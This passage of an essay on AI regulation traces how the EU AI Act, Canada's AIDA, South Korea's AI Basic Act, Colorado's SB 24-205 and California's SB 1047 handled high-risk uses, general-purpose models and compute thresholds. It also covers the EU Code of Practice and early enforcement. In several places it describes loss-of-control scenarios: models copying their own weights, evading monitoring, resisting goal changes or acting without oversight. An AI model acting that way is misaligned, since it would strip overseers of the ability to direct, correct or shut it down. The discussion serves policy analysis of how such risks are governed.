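The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) describes how staff chose the high-risk uses. They began with 132 use cases collected by the international standards body ISO, and added others from a European Parliament report and the public consultation. They judged each one by how widely it was used, whether it had already caused harm or serious concern, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect. They also considered whether those affected could opt out or were in a weak position, whether the result could be reversed, and whether existing law already dealt with the problem.

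The Commission admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, so it used court cases, regulators' decisions and research. As evidence on remote biometric identification, it cited a British appeal court's 2020 ruling on facial recognition by the South Wales police and Sweden's first fine under EU data protection law, over facial recognition in a school. It also cited *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of how accurately commercial programs classify faces by gender, and a 2019 test by the US standards agency NIST of how face recognition performs across demographic groups. When discussing the ban on social scoring, the Commission named SyRI, which the Dutch government used to flag likely welfare fraud, and a system in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe.

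The Commission itself cited disputes and documented failures as reasons for including a use. This is stronger evidence for Boine's claim that scandals shaped the list than the resemblance between the scandals and the list. But it doesn't show that scandals were decisive, because a use could also qualify if people were about to adopt it, and Parliament had already drawn up a largely overlapping list that included recruitment, student grading and loans.

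The Commission's reasons for leaving things out are less consistent. It omitted algorithmic trading because financial regulation already covered it, and elections because it expected two other proposals to deal with them. It left out brokering, taxation and emission controls partly because existing law seemed sufficient and partly because there was little evidence that AI had done harm. EU law had also long banned discrimination in hiring, but the White Paper had treated that law as a reason to add AI rules. The Commission may have judged that equality law worked badly against opaque software. It may also have found hiring hard to leave out because it was cited so widely.

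Predictability was another reason for using a list, and it had little to do with any particular scandal. The Commission considered a law that would state only general criteria and make each provider assess its own system. It accepted that this approach might catch risky uses that its own list missed, but rejected it because companies would struggle to work out whether the law applied to them. Gross likewise told the member states, optimistically, that a list would let companies "easily and immediately check" whether they were covered. The final Act still required the Commission to publish guidelines with a comprehensive set of examples by February 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* date from May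 2026, after that deadline, and were still open to comment.

The method also kept general-purpose models off the list, whether or not anyone intended it. Staff screened a collection of use cases, so a model with many possible uses could not be a candidate, however dangerous it was.

### What the Commission could add later

Article 7 of the proposal let the Commission add entries without going back to Parliament and the Council. A new entry had to fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. According to Gross's slides, the Commission could not delete an entry, change the areas, or add a lower-risk use.

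The Commission could have used these powers to deal quickly with a new type of hiring software, but it would have needed a new law for a danger outside the eight areas. The criteria also favored harms with a documented record, which loss of control did not have in 2021. One criterion was whether a use had already caused harm or significant concern, "as demonstrated by reports or documented allegations" to national authorities. The *Explanatory Memorandum* describes the list as limited to systems whose risks had materialized or were likely to do so in the near future.

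The list covered some accidents of that kind. Kolt's imagined system, which learns to switch off water treatment plants unnoticed, would probably have been high-risk, because Annex III covers safety components in the water supply, including any component whose malfunction endangers health or safety. That classification would have depended on where the system was used. The same model matched no entry when it was writing code or running experiments inside its developer's offices.

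### Why a general-purpose model had no place in the scheme

The draft Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Commission took the idea from product safety law, where it works well. A wrist sensor counts as a medical device if it is sold for detecting heart disease, but much the same sensor sold for counting steps does not. Sellers have to tell customers what a product is for, so regulators can usually find out too.

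In June 2020 OpenAI began offering developers access to GPT-3. It did not market the model for any use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, so GPT-3 carried no high-risk duties. A recruitment firm that built a résumé screener on GPT-3 and sold it under its own name would have been the provider of a high-risk system. Among other duties, it would have had to ensure that the training data were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", even though it would not have seen most of the data and would have had no right to demand it.

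The draft's reference to "reasonably foreseeable misuse" did not bring GPT-3 into the high-risk category. A provider had to consider such misuse only when managing the risks of a system that was already high-risk, not when deciding whether it was high-risk. Testing also depended on purpose, since test procedures did not need to go beyond what was necessary to achieve the intended purpose. Under that rule, an evaluator has nothing to test against if a model has no particular purpose. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) makes the same point about the tiers as a whole, because general-purpose AI is by definition not limited to a purpose that would place it in one of them.

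The 2021 draft excluded internal deployment of powerful models more through its list of high-risk uses than through the usual focus on products for sale. The draft applied when a provider put a system into service, which included supplying it "for own use". A European company that built a recruiting tool, as Amazon did, and tried it only on its own applicants would therefore have been covered without ever selling it. A developer that used a powerful model internally would also have put it into service, but for a purpose that was not on the list.

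The Commission knew that AI was versatile. The *Impact Assessment* calls it "an emerging general-purpose technology" on its second page. It also notes in a footnote that most AI systems in use still followed rules written by programmers. AI seemed versatile as a field, with each system still built for a particular task. That was a fair description of the market in April 2021, although GPT-3 had been released ten months earlier.

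### The Council excludes general-purpose systems, then admits them

EU laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a first compromise (Council of the European Union, 2021). It rewrote the classification rules and updated Annex III, notably to cover digital infrastructure. It also added provisions on general-purpose systems, which mostly spelled out what the Commission's definitions already implied. Under a new Article 52a, offering such a system did not by itself bring anyone under the regulation. A recital gave image recognition, translation and question answering as examples of what these systems do, and stated that they had no intended purpose in the law's sense. Anyone who put one to a high-risk use under their own name would become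 the provider.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this position in May. Its draft required developers of general-purpose systems to meet several of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management and accuracy, if others might use their systems as high-risk systems or as parts of them. Developers could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith.

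The largest developers preferred something closer to the Slovenian version. Google and Microsoft argued that the duties should fall on whoever applied a system to a high-risk use. In September 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system, although others could put its capabilities to high-risk use. In October the US government warned European governments that the proposed duties would be burdensome and in some cases technically impossible to meet. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had campaigned since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. There was also a commercial case for covering them, because if American developers had no duties, small European firms would have to answer for models they could not inspect.

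The Council adopted its general approach, the position it takes into talks with Parliament, on December 6, 2022, under the Czech presidency. It kept the French principle but postponed its effect until the Commission had consulted, studied the impact and decided in a later act how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. The Council kept the exemption for developers that ruled out high-risk uses. Smuha and Yeung call these provisions modest, and note that the Council also narrowed the definition of AI and let providers assess for themselves whether a listed system was really high-risk. This gave companies a way to leave the list, whereas the Commission had rejected self-assessment in 2021 as a way to catch risky uses the list had missed.

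European governments started writing rules for general-purpose systems before most voters had heard of one. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, six months after the French draft and five days after the date on the Council's text. Smuha and Yeung attribute the general-purpose provisions to the popularity of large language models and of applications such as ChatGPT, but the dates rule out at least ChatGPT as a cause. Something other than public alarm could therefore put these systems on the agenda.

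The Council nevertheless regulated general-purpose systems through the list of high-risk uses. A developer had duties only because someone might turn its system into a hiring tool, a credit score or another high-risk product, and those duties were adapted from the rules for such products. Neither the French draft nor the general approach used a compute threshold or required tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer that sincerely forbade every use in Annex III could avoid the duties altogether, even if its model was hard to control. The final Act replaced this approach with a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

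### Canada: an empty definition, then a list

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was one part of Bill C-27, which dealt mainly with privacy. AIDA required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether those measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system, and notify the minister if it caused or was likely to cause material harm. The bill left the government to define "high-impact" later, in regulations. Critics objected that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing what it would cover.

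AIDA is a useful comparison because its first version had no list of high-risk uses. In principle the government could have defined high impact by training compute and covered frontier models without changing the statute, but it gave no sign of wanting to. A companion paper of March 2023 named the systems it had in mind: software that screens people for jobs or services, biometric systems, systems that can influence behavior on a large scale, and systems critical to health and safety. The bill's narrow definition of harm, which Kolt had criticized, also suggested this focus. The flagship domains influenced how officials expected to use the law even though the bill did not list them.

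The minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee proposals for amendments in October and November 2023. They would have put seven classes of high-impact system into the statute:

- decisions about employment, including recruitment and pay
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, and at what cost
- biometric identification and the assessment of behavior or state of mind
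- moderating and ranking content on online platforms
- healthcare and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- assistance to the police

The same amendments would have given developers of general-purpose systems separate duties. Before first making such a system available, a developer would have had to assess the adverse effects of its intended and foreseeable uses, reduce the risks of harm and bias, test those measures, describe the system's capabilities and limits, and help the public recognize its output as artificial. These duties would have applied whether or not anyone used the system for one of the seven classes. Officials drafted them when they finally wrote down a list of uses, a year after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to general-purpose systems.

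The bill lapsed without becoming law when Parliament was prorogued (its session formally ended) on January 6, 2025, after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. The committee was still working through the privacy part of the bill at the time.

### South Korea: two triggers in one statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. One set of duties applies to "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed area. The statute lists ten areas: energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. A separate article covers systems trained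 with more than a certain amount of computation, regardless of their use. A decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

| | High-impact AI | AI above the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant effect on life, safety or rights, in a listed area | At least 10²⁶ FLOP in training, plus the decree's further conditions |
| Before release | Check whether the system counts as high-impact, with the option of asking the ministry | No separate step |
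| Managing risk | Draw up and carry out a risk management plan | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| Other duties | Explain results and the main criteria behind them as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human supervision, keep records | Monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on how the company has met its duties |

A system can meet both tests. If a hospital supplier built a diagnostic service on a model above the threshold, the supplier would have duties because of the service, and the model's developer would have duties because of the model. Only the duties in the middle column would apply to a small résumé screener, and only those in the right column would apply to a very large model that nobody had yet put to a particular use. The EU's 2021 proposal did not divide duties this way.

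However, the duties for large models are thin. The Act refers to risks and safety incidents in general and doesn't name loss of control. It defines a developer as a company that develops AI and provides it, so it may not cover a model that a company only uses internally. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and for the duties in the table it applies only when a company ignores such an order. The government also promised at least a year without fines. On the four tests for an institutional home, the ministry has some power to obtain information and order changes, and it can draw on a national AI safety institute for expertise. But its mandate covers the risk only in broad terms, and the ministry also has to promote the AI industry, the subject of much of the Act.

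### Whether a list keeps model rules out

A law can list high-risk uses and also set rules for models. South Korea has both in one statute, Canada's minister proposed both in the same letters, and the EU ended up with both. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, classifies the EU's Act, Canada's bill and a Brazilian one as hybrids that target both applications and technology. Leaving out the list does not necessarily lead to model rules, since AIDA's first version had neither.

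The order in which lawmakers worked seems to have mattered more. The EU had a finished structure by April 2021, and when the Council came to general-purpose systems, it first tried to fit them into that structure, with the weak results described above. South Korea's legislators voted two years after ChatGPT's release and seven months after their government hosted an international summit on AI safety in Seoul. They could add a compute threshold as a separate trigger, following examples already in use abroad. Three cases, one of them a failed bill, are too few to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the date. Legislators anywhere in 2021 would have struggled to choose a threshold for models that few people had used.

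A law's focus on uses or models does not predict whether it lets regulators halt a system, either. AIDA fits poorly with Kolt's explanation of why laws omit this power. Its original text limited the definition of harm to individuals, yet would have let the minister order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The Korean ministry can order a halt only after finding a violation. Korean legislators, unlike the Canadian drafters of 2022, had the largest models in mind, but a developer that identified a serious danger in such a model, reported it faithfully and carried on might have broken no rule. This fits Kaminski's account better, in which lawmakers turn to assessments and reports whatever harm they are thinking about.

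## 2022 to 2026: Europe adds a separate chapter for general-purpose models

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, according to Gstrein and colleagues. The Council had adopted its position on the AI Act within a week of the launch, so Parliament was the first EU institution to write its text with ChatGPT in mind. The Council's position tied a developer's duties to possible high-risk uses. The 2023 negotiations replaced that approach with a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

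### Parliament turns to foundation models

Parliament's position of June 14, 2023 placed duties on anyone who supplied a foundation model, roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose model. Before release, the developer would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have had to test the model for qualities such as predictability and cybersecurity, document it and register it in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data as well. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a record of the law's passage, the position also proposed an AI Office to coordinate investigations across borders.

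These duties applied whether or not a model had a high-risk use, but much of the reasoning behind them came from the older debate about such uses. Gstrein and colleagues say Parliament aimed to address harms such as language bias early in a model's development, whatever product the model was later used in. The duties were also the same for large and small foundation models. Concern about bias could therefore lead legislators to regulate models, but it gave them no reason to single out the most capable ones.

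### The argument for regulating frontier models

That reason came from other researchers in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) described models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

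Their argument rests on three problems, each of which also weakens a law based on intended purpose. Dangerous capabilities can arise without the developer expecting or noticing them, so the developer's description of the product may omit them. Once a model is widely available, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse, and forbidding it in the instructions won't help much. Models can also spread quickly, for instance when a developer publishes one online, and after that nobody can take it back.

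Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted governments to step in during development as well as after release. They called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators know what companies are building, and enforcement through a supervisory authority or licenses. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well it can be controlled, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. For later models, they suggested assessing risk before training starts and avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation to the next.

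It was an argument about the future. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models then in use had such capabilities, and they conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Some of the 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that could afford a license more easily than a new competitor could. This is a good reason to be suspicious of licensing, but less so of testing and reporting, which would mostly have burdened those same companies. (Kolt was also a contributor, although the paper notes that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim.)

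### The argument for regulating only uses

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and that the Act should regulate applications. For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish model cards (short documents describing a model's abilities, limits and test results) and follow a code of conduct that initially carried no sanctions. Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting earlier that month over the same demand.

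The three governments had commercial reasons for their position. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were trying to catch up with American developers, and both lobbied against the model rules. But there is also a respectable argument that hospitals and banks know how a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan refusal would affect the people they serve, while the developer of the underlying model doesn't. In 2023 legislators also had little evidence about which tests of a general-purpose model were worth requiring, and might have written poor ones into law.

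Much depends on whether one finds loss of control plausible, as with the exception that Wang and colleagues allow. A rule for employers and their vendors can cover every case of biased hiring, but it would not cover a model that escaped, or that a thief copied from the developer's servers, before any product existed.

### The December deal

Spain, which chaired the Council's side of the talks, had suggested in October that only the most capable models should carry the heavier duties. Negotiators followed that approach in the final deal, which they reached on December 8, 2023, after what Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon. The deal gave every provider of a general-purpose model some light duties and added more for those whose models posed systemic risk. It dropped the term "foundation model". It kept the codes from the three governments' paper, but as a way for companies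 to show that they complied with binding duties, and companies that failed to meet those duties could be fined.

The dividing line suited the governments that had objected. In December 2023 the Commission expected OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini to fall above it, but no European company was known to have trained a model that large. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

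The EU built its law around hiring tools and similar uses, but the chapter on general-purpose models also covers the most capable ones. It is harder to say how much the chapter lets anyone do about them.

### The compute threshold

The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

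High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A regulator can't easily measure that, so the law uses training compute as a proxy. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text as of July 2026, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

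Developers can estimate the figure before training begins. The usual rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, in which every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and trains it on 10 trillion tokens:

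6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is just above the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission. With half as much data, the total would be 6 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply. For comparison, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of a training run at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros.

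Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count under the rule. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token could be trained on 15 trillion tokens with 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold.

This is one reason critics think training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed compute as a first filter, warned that better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, an ability that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024 will take 10²⁵ in mid-2026 and fall below the threshold after that. Developers can also improve a finished model's results considerably by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and that computation doesn't count as training.

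The threshold also covers models that have fallen behind. The law still presumes that a model that barely passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 matches the leading models, though they have since advanced beyond it. The Act's preamble, in *AI Act Documents*, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art, but the number was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

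Still, compute has an advantage over better measures of danger, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it has a model to test. For models below the threshold, the law relies on designation by the European Commission. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. The Commission also mentions test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. But it can designate only models it knows about, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to report its model.

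### What developers must do, and when

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses systemic risk (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). These rules mostly help customers and copyright holders. For instance, a recruitment firm that builds a résumé screener on another company's model now has a right to information about that model, which the 2021 draft did not provide.

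Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, which is unusual in a law based on product safety.

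It is less clear whether these duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's 2024 document does not let developers of systemic-risk models use the exception for purely internal processes.

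Suppose an AI company uses an unreleased model to write and check the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe. The Commission could argue that the model is essential to the chatbot, so the duties apply. If the model only runs experiments for the research department, the company can point to the exclusion for research and development. The same difficulty has come up in practice. According to the New York Times, as summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left one serious incident that summer in a "murky area" for enforcement.

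### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and does not specify which tests a developer should run or when to report an incident. Those details are in the July 2025 Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

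The Code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources. Companies now have to test for loss of control, seven years after the EU's expert group argued over a footnote about it.

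A developer that follows the Code works through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers and states which safeguards each tier requires. One tier for loss of control might begin where a model could copy itself to an outside server without anyone noticing.
2. It runs lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release. The assessment has to consider what the model is able to do, what it tends to do, and how harm could follow. A model might be able to get around its restrictions but never try, or it might try often and fail.
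3. It brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed or it cannot find anyone qualified.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, or restrict or hold back the model.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, and keeps monitoring the model afterwards.

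A developer's deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm. It has two days if its model may have helped cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights (its parameters) out of the company. It has ten days after a death and fifteen after other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

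Much of this resembles what Anderljung and colleagues proposed, except that nobody has to approve the model. The company defines its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable, and the AI Office reads the report at about the time customers get access. The incident rules also apply only when there is harm or a breach. If a model tried to disable its monitoring during a test and engineers stopped it in time, the company might mention this in its next model report but would probably not have to report it urgently.

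Companies can choose whether to sign the code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting them.

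### Documents, evaluations, withdrawals and fines

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which holds most of the formal powers. The Commission's online edition of the Act lists these powers in order of severity. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for its documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

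Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with such a request among the grounds for a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

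A law like this can help separate Kolt's explanation for missing stop powers from Kaminski's. The drafters had the most capable models in mind and included a power to take a model off the market, as Kolt's account would predict. But withdrawal and recall are also the standard remedies of product safety law, which lets authorities take a faulty toy off the shelves, so the drafters may have carried them over from there. The rest of the chapter looks as Kaminski would expect, since a developer assesses its own model, writes a report and needs no permission to proceed.

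### The first months of enforcement

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, had found supervision very cooperative until then.

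Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions to Euractiv but did not name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A model that steals itself is a clear case of loss of control, so enforcement covered loss of control from the first month. Some developers of the most advanced models got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about specific safety incidents.

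Estimates of the staff behind these requests differ slightly. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and The New York Times counted about 40 in the safety unit in September. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people, but according to Soares those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

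The office can get help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, both mentioned in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

Most of what these people know about a model comes from its developer, which calculates the training compute, reports that it has crossed the threshold, chooses many of the tests and writes up the results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories include two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' "self-declarations" and ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about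 compute and test results. They also want the Commission to go beyond requesting information and to evaluate models, remove them from the market and fine providers.

A confidential whistleblower channel gives the AI Office an independent source of information. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the channel opened in late November 2025 and that employees, contractors and shareholders can use it anonymously. An insider might reveal that a company left a bad test result out of its report. But the office can't rely on someone coming forward, and it could check a result directly only through its own evaluation under Article 92.

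### The AI Office as an institutional home

The office's mandate largely covers loss of control. The Act's operative articles refer only to systemic risk, but its preamble mentions problems of control, the Code requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, and the Commission's statement on enforcement names it. Neither the EU's 2021 draft nor the Korean law, which refers to risk in general, provided a comparable basis for authority.

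The office passes the test of access to information for models on the EU market, because it can demand documents, source code and access to the model, and can fine a company that refuses. Whether it also passes for a model that has never left its developer's own computers depends on how broadly the Commission and eventually the courts read the exclusion for research and development.

Its staff only partly meet the requirement. Unlike New York's DCWP, the AI Office can easily find the companies it must supervise, because few train frontier models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on those companies. A staff of fewer than 40 safety specialists could plausibly question a dozen developers about their methods, but would find it much harder to repeat the developers' tests on every major release. Axel Voss, a German member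 of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like.

The Commission also has only partial power to order a change or a halt. It can have a model withdrawn from the European market, and after an evaluation it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, which might include changing how the company uses the model internally. The Act does not expressly let the Commission stop a training run or shut down a model on the developer's own servers. Most frontier developers keep those servers outside Europe, and a company that withdrew its model from the EU could keep running it there.

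## 2024: Colorado's law on decisions and California's vetoed bill on models

The EU's final AI Act regulates both uses of AI and the models behind them. In 2024, two American states each tried one of these approaches. Colorado enacted SB 24-205, a law on AI that helps make decisions about people, in May. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest models, in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Colorado's law addressed more familiar harms than California's bill, but it never took effect either, and the state replaced it with a narrower law in 2026.

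### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applies to consequential decisions, meaning those with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system is high-risk if, once deployed, it makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in one. A substantial factor is an output that helps to make the decision and could change its outcome.

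Under Colorado's law, a system's actual use would have decided whether it was high-risk, whereas in the EU this depends largely on how the provider describes the product. An employer who pasted résumés into a general chatbot and asked for the ten best would have been using a high-risk system, whatever the chatbot's developer had intended. But the developer's duty of care covered only "intended and contracted uses", so most of the responsibility would have fallen on the employer.

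Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defines such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors someone because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Because the definition includes impact, it covers programs like Amazon's, which can put women at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. It exempts the use of a tool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and opponents later attacked the law for this exemption.

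Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the law set out specific steps. Courts would presume that a company that took them had used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut this. A developer had to give its customers information about the training data, the system's known limits and how it had tested for bias. A deployer had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it. A developer or deployer that discovered that a system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessment under certain conditions.

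Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and could demand a company's assessments and sue under consumer protection law. A rejected applicant could not sue under the new provisions. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation itself while following a recognized risk management framework, such as NIST's.

Colorado's law did not apply to loss of control, because discrimination was the only harm that triggered its duty of care. The law also expressly left companies free to research, develop and test a system before putting it on the market, except for tests under real-world conditions.

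### California's duties before training and before use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, regardless of how the model was used. The compute threshold was ten times the EU's, and the law firm Foley & Lardner notes that it matched the one in an executive order by President Joe Biden. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used well under that amount of compute in training.

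A model had to pass both the compute and cost tests, so falling prices would gradually have raised the amount of compute needed to qualify. At one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million. At 50 cents, a model would need more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations to cost over $100 million. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that only the legislature could change the cost figure, apart from an annual inflation adjustment.

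The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
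- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

The third comes close to loss of control. A model that stole money to rent computers for itself could meet the definition, but only if the damage reached $500 million. The bill therefore also required developers to report lesser incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. These included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the escape of its weights, and a critical failure of its controls.

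A developer's duties would have come in this order:

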